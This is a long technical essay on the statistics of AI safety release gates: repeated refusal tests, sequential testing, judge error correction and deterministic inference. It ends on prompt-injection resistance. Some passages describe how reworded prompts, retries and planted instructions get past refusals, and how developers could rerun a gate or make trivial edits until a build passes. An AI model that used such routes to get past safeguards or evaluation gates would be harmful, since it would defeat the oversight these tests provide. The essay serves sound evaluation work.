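Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation between repeated runs of the same programming problem. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median, five runs give about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%.

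The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and expect higher temperatures to increase the variation between runs. Programming problems may also divide more sharply into easy and hard ones than refusal tests do. A team should therefore estimate the correlation on its own suite. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

The effect of the correlation depends on whether the team wants to estimate the build's average failure rate on new prompts of the same kind or only on the 200 it tested. Suppose the 2,000 results include 100 unsafe responses, a rate of 5%, and ρ is again 0.5. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.2 percentage points for new prompts and about 0.7 points for the tested ones. Treating the results as 2,000 independent trials gives a margin of 1 point, which is too small for new prompts and too large for the tested ones. Zhou and colleagues found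 the same pattern in their data, where the interval that assumed independence was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Reports of safety tests sometimes confuse prompts with responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. That interval doesn't measure how often users would receive a harmful response, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were bad.

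A new prompt costs more than a repeat run because someone has to write and check it. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precision for a fixed budget. When ρ is 0.5, that number is the square root of the ratio of a new prompt's cost to the cost of one run. If a new prompt costs as much as 25 runs, the best number is five runs per prompt.

Repeated ratings from the same judge are also strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. Correlations between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding a second judge that makes different mistakes would therefore help more than asking the same one again.

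A cache can also make results correlated by accident. If it returns the stored answer to a repeated prompt, all ten results are copies of one response. llmci, an open-source tool that runs language-model tests in continuous integration, caches responses to save money but bypasses the cache when a team asks for several rounds.

### Comparing a build with its baseline

A gate can test whether a new build is less safe than its baseline, the earlier build it would replace. Comparing two failure rates takes more data than setting a limit on one. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,679 prompts per build for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

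Those figures assume that each build gets a separate set of prompts. If both builds answer the same prompts, the team can ignore the prompts on which they agree. Say a team runs 500 prompts once on each build, with these results:

| | New build safe | New build unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline safe** | 468 | 12 |
| **Baseline unsafe** | 2 | 18 |

The baseline fails 20 prompts and the new build fails 30. If the team compares only these totals, as though they came from separate samples, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 14 prompts on which the builds differ. If the change had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more going against the new build is

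(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.65%.

The numerator is the number of ways to get 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses. The 1,000 responses looked unremarkable as totals, but they now give strong evidence that the new build is worse on this kind of prompt.

The coin-toss argument treats the prompts as independent. If the 12 new failures all come from one template, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. For the same reason, repeated runs of one prompt can't go into the table as separate entries. The team can instead calculate each build's failure rate on each prompt and test the differences between the builds' rates.

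Both builds should also run at about the same time. llmci can instead store the baseline's scores and compare later builds with them. This halves the number of runs, but a silent update by the provider could then distort the comparison.

McNemar's test also gives all failures equal weight. If a new build fixes 20 minor failures and introduces 12 severe ones, the test favours the new build. Song describes a release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as a ban on leaking personal data. It would pass a gate based on a combined score, so severe harms need their own suite.

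### Several suites at once

Running more suites raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent suites each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable builds, at least one of them will flag an acceptable build 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. This figure is lower if the suites overlap, and it cannot exceed 25%, the sum of the five risks.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the suites. At 1% each, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 4.9%. Each suite then needs stronger evidence to block a build, so it will miss more real regressions unless the team adds trials. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on a testing framework for agents, uses a refinement called Holm's method. It tests the suite with the strongest evidence of a regression at 1%, the next at 1.25% and so on, stopping at the first suite that passes. If the gate blocks a build whenever any suite fails, both methods block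 the same builds, and the only advantage of Holm's method is that it can identify more of the failing suites.

This adjustment is for gates that pass a build unless there is evidence of harm. Other gates pass a build only if every suite shows that the build's failure rate is below a limit. A build that is unsafe in one area must then pass the suite for that area. If that suite has a 5% chance of a false pass, the whole gate has at most a 5% chance, however many other suites there are. The chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of suites, so the team may need more trials, but it doesn't have to tighten each suite's standard of proof.

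### Stopping early without cheating

Running 1,000 trials on a build that fails most of the first 20 wastes money. But stopping early is risky if the team watches the running score and stops when it likes the result. Suppose a team with the 100-trial gate checks the score from the 20th trial onward and passes the build as soon as at least 95% of its responses have been safe. A build with a 10% failure rate then has at least a 39% chance of passing, up from about 6%. The 39% is the chance of at most one failure in the first 20 trials, and every later check gives the build another chance to pass. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to evaluate language models, warns that reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule.

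The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀, an unacceptable rate p₁, a false-alarm risk α for a build at p₀ and a false-pass risk β for a build at p₁. After each trial, it calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at p₁ than at p₀. For *f* unsafe and *s* safe responses, this likelihood ratio is

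L = (p₁/p₀)ᶠ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ˢ.

The ratio L starts at 1. Every unsafe response raises it and every safe response lowers it. The gate blocks the build if L rises to an upper limit A, passes it if L falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise runs another trial.

Wald found the limits by considering every sequence of results that ends in a block. Each sequence is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀, so the same is true of all of them together. The gate should block a build at p₁ with probability 1 − β and a build at p₀ with probability α. Therefore 1 − β ≥ Aα, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for sequences that end in a pass gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald set

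A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

The ratio usually jumps slightly past a limit instead of landing on it, so the real error rates differ a little from the targets, α and β. The sum of the real rates doesn't exceed α + β.

Bhardwaj works through an example in which an agent should pass 90% of trials and 80% is unacceptable, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a false pass. The corresponding failure rates are p₀ = 10% and p₁ = 20%. An unsafe response doubles L, and a safe one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889. The limits are A = 18 and B ≈ 0.105. A build passes if its first 20 responses are all safe. If one response is unsafe, the build needs 25 safe ones to pass, and each further unsafe response raises that number by about six.

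Each unsafe response adds 0.693 to log L, and each safe one subtracts 0.118. The expected number of trials before the test stops is roughly the average final value of log L divided by its average change per trial.

- A build that fails 10% of the time has an average change of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 ≈ −0.0367. It ends at log B = −2.25 in 95% of runs and at log A = 2.89 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.99. The expected number of trials is 1.99/0.0367 ≈ 54.
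- A build that fails 20% of the time has an average change of 0.0444 and an average final value of 2.38, so it also needs about 54 trials.

Bhardwaj gives an average of 52 trials for the acceptable build and 34 for the unacceptable one. The first figure is close, but the second is far too low. Wald's formula gives the minimum average for any sequential test with these error rates, and no such test could average 34 trials on the unacceptable build. With a sign error in one of them corrected, the paper's formulas give 54 trials for both builds. Bhardwaj puts the equivalent fixed plan at 109 trials, so the expected saving is about half for both builds, not 52% for the acceptable build and 69% for the unacceptable one.

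The saving is smaller for builds whose failure rates fall between the two rates. At a failure rate of about 14.5%, L has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 80 trials on average. Some runs take much longer, because Wald's rule sets no maximum number of trials.

Rare failures also limit the saving from sequential testing, which can reject a bad build quickly but needs hundreds of trials to approve a good one. Suppose a team accepts a failure rate of 0.1%, rejects a rate of 1%, and sets the risk of each kind of wrong decision at 5%. Each safe response is weak evidence, so even a build with no failures needs 326 trials to pass. Acceptable builds take about 390 trials on average and unacceptable ones about 190, compared with 628 for a fixed plan that allows two failures.

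The trials must also be comparable. If the suite starts with its easiest prompts, a weak build can pass before it reaches the hard ones, so the team should shuffle the order. Running one prompt repeatedly tests only the failure rate for that prompt. Bhardwaj's framework can also start the test from a previous version's results. This is risky in the 90% and 80% example, because if the previous version gave 20 safe responses in a row, L is already below the lower limit and the new build passes without any trials.

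Newer methods allow more freedom about when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which include Wald's likelihood ratio and work like a gambler's winnings. The auditor starts with one unit and bets against the claim that the build is acceptable. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 units is at most 5%. An auditor who blocks the build only at that point can therefore stop at any time, and even choose new prompts along the way, while keeping the false-alarm risk at or below 5%.

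*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the team starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it after each trial. The updated distribution depends on the starting assumptions but not on why the team stopped. The paper warns that the decision to stop can be unsound if the team chooses test items adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation.

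### When the result is inconclusive

A sequential test that reaches its maximum number of trials between the two limits has not shown whether the build is acceptable. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, inconclusive. In AgentAssay's basic version, the software runs a fixed number of trials and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share that pass. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is above the threshold, a fail if it is all below, and inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it passes 180 of 200, the lower end is just above 85% and the verdict is a pass.

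A release pipeline must still handle an inconclusive build, and existing methods do this differently. AgentAssay sends it to a person for review. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the score and reports it separately. llmci can average several rounds and block only a regression that exceeds the allowed size by more than run-to-run noise. It reports smaller regressions as "not enforced" and lets them pass, so a noisier test lets larger regressions through.

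How the pipeline treats an inconclusive verdict can matter more than the statistics behind the verdict. With AgentAssay's interval, 50 trials and an 85% threshold, a build whose true pass rate is 90% passes only 11% of the time and is inconclusive the other 89%. A build whose true rate is 75% fails 49% of the time and is inconclusive in almost all the remaining runs. Treating inconclusive as a pass therefore releases the weak build about half the time, while treating it as a fail blocks the good build 89% of the time.

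For a hard gate on safety, an inconclusive result should at least hold the release while the team runs more trials. The extra trials must follow a rule set beforehand, such as Wald's, and the team must pool the new results with the earlier ones, because discarding the earlier results and starting again is just another retry. If most builds end up inconclusive, the gate has too few trials for its threshold, and reviewers will soon approve builds out of habit.

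Missing data needs a different response because there is no partial evidence to add to. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that reported a pass although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The software tested for observed violations, and checks that never ran had produced none. Builds kept passing for two weeks. The fix added a third value, "unable to determine", and made the gate fail when checks were missing.

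### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested the framework in 7,605 trials, at a total cost of $227, with five models and three kinds of agent, which handled online shopping, customer support and programming. The main comparison used four of the models. A fixed plan ran 100 trials per check, while Wald's test stopped after 22, hence the paper's claimed 78% saving.

The agents passed every trial in that comparison. When every trial passes, Wald's test always stops after the same number of trials, which depends only on its settings. The average was therefore 22 trials, with a standard deviation of zero. The 78% reduction in trials, compared with a fixed plan of 100, is the result for an agent that never fails. It doesn't measure how many trials the test needs when some fail, or how often the test catches a regression. Bhardwaj reports a detection rate of zero for both the fixed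 plan and Wald's test, because there was no drop in the pass rate to detect.

The paper also reports that behavioural fingerprinting detected changes 86% of the time. A fingerprint summarises how an agent worked, including which tools it called, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. These features could give early warning that an agent has changed, but a longer answer isn't necessarily unsafe. The 86% figure can't separate useful warnings from false alarms without a known regression for the method to find.

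The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. This analysis can find past violations, but a new build has no recordings, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking a new version for regressions requires fresh runs.

The experiments show that the framework can run repeated trials cheaply and stop early on agents that do well. They included no deliberate attacks, so they provide no evidence about refusal or injection-resistance tests. For typical pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends a maximum of 30 trials per scenario as adequate for detecting a drop of 15 percentage points or more. But a safety team may need to detect a rise in failures from 0.1% to 1%, and no build could pass that test in 30 trials. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions, which would measure how often the framework catches a worse agent, were still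 in preparation when the paper appeared.

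## How often refusal results change when the same test is repeated

The calculations so far have treated each prompt's failure rate as known. Three studies have measured how much refusal results vary by sending models the same harmful requests repeatedly. Their figures range from a fraction of a percent to more than a quarter of all prompts. The studies count different things, and scoring mistakes cause some of the changes in results.

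### Prompts that change label between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four openly downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any jailbreak wording. Larsen ran every request 20 times on each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

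The table shows the share of prompts that got more than one label.

| Model | All 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A gate usually runs at one temperature, so the last two columns are closer to what a team would see. The figures count every prompt with at least one response that differs from the rest, so they are not failure rates. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged the three labels into safe and unsafe, the average over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% with it counted as safe.

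A higher temperature made the labels less consistent, but it didn't make the models more harmful on average. The lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, came at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that some responses at that setting may be too incoherent to help with the request.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed, and sorted the prompts by keyword. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A team whose suite contains few borderline requests can therefore expect fewer changes than the reported averages.

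Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed 92.5% of the time with the majority label from all 20 runs. When the temperature was fixed, agreement with the majority of five runs was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures overstate how reliable a single run is as a safety gate, because that run is one of those used to determine the majority and because a majority label hides any weakness that appears in only a minority of runs.

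Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, which raises agreement with the majority to 95.1%. But a prompt that fails 30% of the time would still pass all three runs about a third of the time.

Models fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model combinations (about 13%). In the median of these, the model complied in about half of its responses, so a few runs would usually have exposed the weakness. The experiment was much less suited to detecting rare failures, because 20 runs of a prompt with a 1% failure rate would show no failures 82% of the time.

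### Three samples against a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared light and heavy sampling on the same 90 prompts, which cover 18 risk categories. Both versions used temperature 0. The light version took three responses per prompt and scored them from 0 to 1, while the heavy version took 100 and counted failures. The study tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, but gives the full breakdown for only two smaller ones.

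With light sampling, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With heavy sampling, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. The 9,000 responses from each model received these labels:

| Label | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Score on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | 92.18% | 80.50% | 1 |
| No explicit refusal | 0.46% | 14.14% | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 1.26% | 5.36% | 0 |
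| Incoherent | 6.10% | 0.00% | 0 |

Broadwater concludes that light sampling can substantially understate risk, but taking more samples makes an average more precise without pushing it in either direction. Applying the 0–1 scale to the labels in the table gives scores of 0.924 and 0.876, still well below 0.989 and 0.978. With 270 responses per model in the light version, chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The two versions probably differed in how they generated or scored responses, so comparing them doesn't give good evidence for the effect of repetition alone.

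Repeating a test finds more prompts that can fail. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower when each prompt was sampled many times, as expected, since each sample is another chance to fail.

The labels also show that the gap between models depends on how failure is defined. If only harmful responses count, Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding responses without an explicit refusal raises the ratio to 11, and adding incoherent ones lowers it to 2.5. Under the judge's instructions, a harmless answer to a harmful request counted as a failure unless it clearly refused, so a model that politely steered the user towards something legal would fail. A team has to decide how to count such responses before it can set a meaningful threshold.

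### Changes caused by batching

Kadadekar kept the temperature at 0 and varied how the server batched requests, which can change the last digits of a model's scores. In the first experiment, which used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automated scorer found that safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons, compared with 0.14% for ordinary tasks. A person then reviewed 63 of the apparent changes, judged only 17 to be real, and attributed the other 46 to scorer errors, such as misclassifying a refusal that was worded differently. Correcting for these errors reduced the rate to about 0.16%, but that figure depends on one reviewer's judgement.

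A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than other labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. Labels changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. Automated pattern matching assigned these labels, so some of the changes are probably false. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. A team can measure that without a judge by comparing the model's outputs for the same prompts at two batch sizes.

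The last experiment retested 55 unstable items with batch-invariant arithmetic, which removed all 22 label changes. It also removed all 25 changes to the text, so the result doesn't depend on the scorer's accuracy. The experiment covered one serving system and three small models.

Kadadekar's corrected rate is far below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0. Larsen counted any change among five runs, used three labels and did not correct for the judge's errors. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, it would produce about 51 of the 81 changes that Larsen recorded for that model. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such prompts. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the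 inconsistency.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that changes in individual verdicts can largely cancel out. They repeated tests at temperature 0 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. But in the nine conditions for which they list a repeat, the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts changed by at most two percentage points. A gate that limits the total number of failures would therefore be much steadier than one that requires every prompt to pass.

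### The shortage of repeat tests on frontier models

Few published studies repeat refusal tests on the strongest models of 2026. The experiments above used small models, except for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Evidence on newer commercial models comes from narrower tests.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to rate a pseudoscientific claim about the genetics of human groups. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another. Even at temperature 0, it refused in some runs and gave a rating in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website but in none through the API. One prompt can't establish a general rate, but the difference between the website and the API is a good reason to test a model through the same route that the product uses.

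*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a test that offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choices between a gamble and a sure outcome. On one task, the service refused 89% of calls when the prompt listed the gamble first and 1% when it listed the sure outcome first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason. The questions were harmless and their wording differed, so the result doesn't measure how consistently the model refuses harmful requests. It does show that a component outside the model can determine whether a call is refused.

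These results don't establish whether frontier models are more or less consistent than small ones. A team that uses a frontier model can measure how consistently its own product refuses by running its test suite several times on an unchanged build before making any test a hard gate.

### How judge errors distort a low failure rate

Judges can agree on most responses but still often disagree about which ones are failures. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses. Their labels matched 89.1% of the time, mostly on obvious refusals. But one judge found full compliance in 5.6% of responses and the other in 8.3%. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labeled as full compliance, both labeled only 1,417 that way.

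Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will on average report a rate of

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

The first term counts unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second counts safe ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%. Out of 1,000 responses, 10 are unsafe and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 990 safe ones. The reported rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

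This judge would flag 2% of responses even from a perfectly safe build. A team that applied a 1% limit to the uncorrected rate would block almost every build, given enough trials. Running each prompt several times makes the problem worse if one flag is enough to fail the prompt. With ten runs, the judge would wrongly fail a safe prompt 18% of the time.

The judge's errors also make builds harder to compare. If the judge is equally accurate on both, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.88 here. A rise from 1% to 2% would be reported as a rise from 2.9% to 3.8%. The false flags also add random variation, so the team would need more trials to detect the change.

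#### What audits of real judges found

The judge in the example is better than some that researchers use. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 270 responses and reported a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. Both rates are shares of all 270 responses. The formula requires dividing false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of unsafe ones, which gives about 13% for both. A team that used the published rates in the formula would greatly underestimate the number of false flags.

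Judges' accuracy also depends on what they are judging. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found close agreement between a judge and a person on 185 responses (0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), judges flagged 352 responses to harmless prompts, nearly eight times the number that people considered harmful. The judges tended to react to sensitive words, and taking a majority vote among several of them didn't solve the problem.

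Zhang and colleagues traced one failure to their judge, which was supposed to detect successful jailbreaks but in effect flagged any response that wasn't a refusal. It flagged 61% to 70% of responses to ordinary harmless requests, and on harmful requests the share it flagged was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. Such a judge might look accurate on a suite made up only of harmful prompts, so a team should also try its judge on harmless ones.

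*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 attack responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. Some attacks made these false flags more likely. One tried up to 10,000 variations of a request and kept the response a judge rated most harmful, which finds the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These were unusually hard cases because one judge had already flagged every response, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate judges are on plain refusals.

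#### When the error rate changes with the build

A judge's accuracy can change when a developer changes the product. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and a person checked the judge's labels for 855 pairs of responses.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
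| Safe responses that the judge flagged | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Flags that were wrong | 31% | 39% |

Adding memory raised the agents' rate of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points. The judge's labels showed a 20-point rise because it also flagged far more of the safe responses as unsafe. If the real increase had been smaller, a gate could have blocked the new build mostly because of the judge's errors.

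### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test's errors distort estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. People label a set of responses, and comparing their labels with the judge's gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

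The estimates are uncertain, and the corrected rate inherits that uncertainty. For *n* trials, with *m*₀ safe and *m*₁ unsafe responses in the human-labelled set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited number of trials, uncertainty about specificity and uncertainty about sensitivity. When failures are rare, *p*² is tiny, so the last term hardly matters. With 1,000 trials, 200 labelled safe responses and 100 labelled unsafe ones, the specificity term is more than three times as large as the trials term. Extra labels should therefore go mainly to safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, for example ten responses of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

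For rare failures, having people check every flag and remove the mistakes often works better than estimating how many flags are wrong. In the example, they would review about 29 responses and find 9 that are truly unsafe. The team then divides by the judge's sensitivity to account for the unsafe responses it missed, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 unsafe responses in 1,000. The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error around the 1% estimate.

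| How the team handles judge error | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| The judge is perfect | 0.6 points |
| The judge's error rates are known exactly | 1.2 points |
| Estimated from 200 safe and 100 unsafe labelled responses | 2.5 points |
| People check every flag, and sensitivity comes from 100 unsafe responses | 0.7 points |

Checking the flags takes fewer labels in this case and leaves much less uncertainty. But the 100 unsafe responses used to measure sensitivity must resemble the ones the build produces. If the build fails in a new way that the judge doesn't recognise, the team will still underestimate the failure rate. People can also check a random sample of passed responses, but even if they find nothing unsafe among 300 passes, the rule of three implies that nearly 1% of passes could still be unsafe.

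The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations of products that don't exist, estimated specificity for one dataset from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

A correction measured on one build may be wrong for another, because the judge's error rates can change. For the agents with memory, using the judge's error rates from the agents without memory would give a corrected failure rate of 32%, when the person found 20.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can even reverse a comparison. In a test on biology questions, such a correction ranked the better of two models as worse, with high apparent confidence. The distortion is larger for weaker judges, which have a smaller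 Se + Sp − 1. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction between them. For a release gate, this means collecting some new labels whenever a change affects the style or length of responses.

CIGate, an open-source tool from 2026, applies the correction in continuous integration. It blocks a build only when there is strong evidence that a corrected score has dropped below the baseline by more than an allowed amount. It doesn't gate on a score if the judge is no better than chance or the uncertainty is too large. In its demonstration, with a simulated judge and 60 test cases, a refusal score with a 95% interval of 55.9% to 91.9% passed despite falling 16.7 points below the baseline. Accounting for uncertainty makes this kind of gate more lenient, because an uncertain drop doesn't count as a failure, but it would make a safety gate stricter if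 the gate required proof of a low failure rate.

Human labels are imperfect too. Two experts who labelled responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had an agreement score of 0.69 on the same scale, where 1 is perfect. The correction can recover the rate that human reviewers would report, but reviewers may still disagree about what should count as unsafe.

### Whether deterministic inference solves the problem

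One possible remedy is to make the model fully deterministic by using batch-invariant arithmetic and either a fixed seed or a temperature of 0. This makes failures easier to reproduce and stops anyone from turning a fail into a pass just by rerunning the gate.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that existing methods cause about a twofold slowdown, and they warn that a model can look deterministic by accident. In tests on a small model, batching never changed the gap between the two highest scores when texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens it changed the gap at about 54% of steps for two of the three batch sizes. A team that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was deterministic.

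#### One draw is still one draw

Suppose each of 300 prompts produces an unsafe response in 1% of draws. A deterministic gate might find one failure or five by chance. Rerunning the gate will give the same number, so the result looks precise, but it is no more accurate than the result of an ordinary run.

Even a harmless change to the wording of the system prompt alters the model's output probabilities and can change its responses to prompts where refusal is uncertain. The gate may then block the build even though the underlying failure rate is the same. A developer can also keep making trivial edits until the build passes.

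Testing at temperature 0 can also misstate how often customers get refusals if the product uses a higher temperature. Suppose that, for one prompt, the model's first word has an 80% chance of starting a refusal and a 20% chance of starting a compliant answer. At temperature 0 the model always refuses, so the test always passes, but at temperature 1 about one customer in five gets an unsafe answer. If the chance of compliance were 55%, the test would always fail, although nearly half of customers would get a refusal.

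Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that deterministic testing systematically underestimates rare dangerous responses. Evidence on average failure rates is more mixed. In Broadwater's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8, though most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text. The other three models' failure rates changed little. Testing at the wrong temperature can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

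#### Making the product deterministic as well

A team could also serve its customers with the same deterministic settings. A test prompt would then get the same response in the product as in the gate, as long as the rest of the input was identical. But customers word their requests differently, and deterministic settings don't prevent small differences in wording from changing the outcome. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o altered versions of prompts that they normally refuse. Both models refused more than 94% of the versions, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one version that was not refused. Joshi and colleagues point out that deterministic serving also helps attackers, because an attack that works once will keep working.

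Serving software can also affect the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which changing only this software moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 percentage points. If a team runs its gate on a deterministic server and its product on a faster one, it may be testing a system that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

Verma separates three goals that people often group together as reproducibility: identical text, stable outcomes on each task, and stable overall statistics. Identical text helps with debugging, but a release gate needs a reliable estimate of the failure rate, which is an overall statistic.

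A team that controls its own server can run each prompt with, for example, ten recorded seeds at the temperature its customers use. The same build will then always get the same total, and that total will reflect ten responses per prompt instead of one. If developers start tuning the build to those seeds, the team can keep them for debugging and choose new ones for each release. Teams that rent a model usually can't control the server's arithmetic, so they have to account for the variation when they choose the number of trials and the threshold.

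## What injection-resistance tests show and what they miss

An average failure rate is a good target when unsafe responses come up by chance. But an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's data can retry a failed attack or write a better one. A gate that runs each test once, using attacks collected months earlier, doesn't account for retries or improved attacks.

### An attacker who can retry

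Retrying helps an attacker just as it helps a user who resamples a harmful prompt. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker can also spread the attempts across different people. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works once in 1,000 attempts and an agent summarises every inbox, the attack will succeed once on average.

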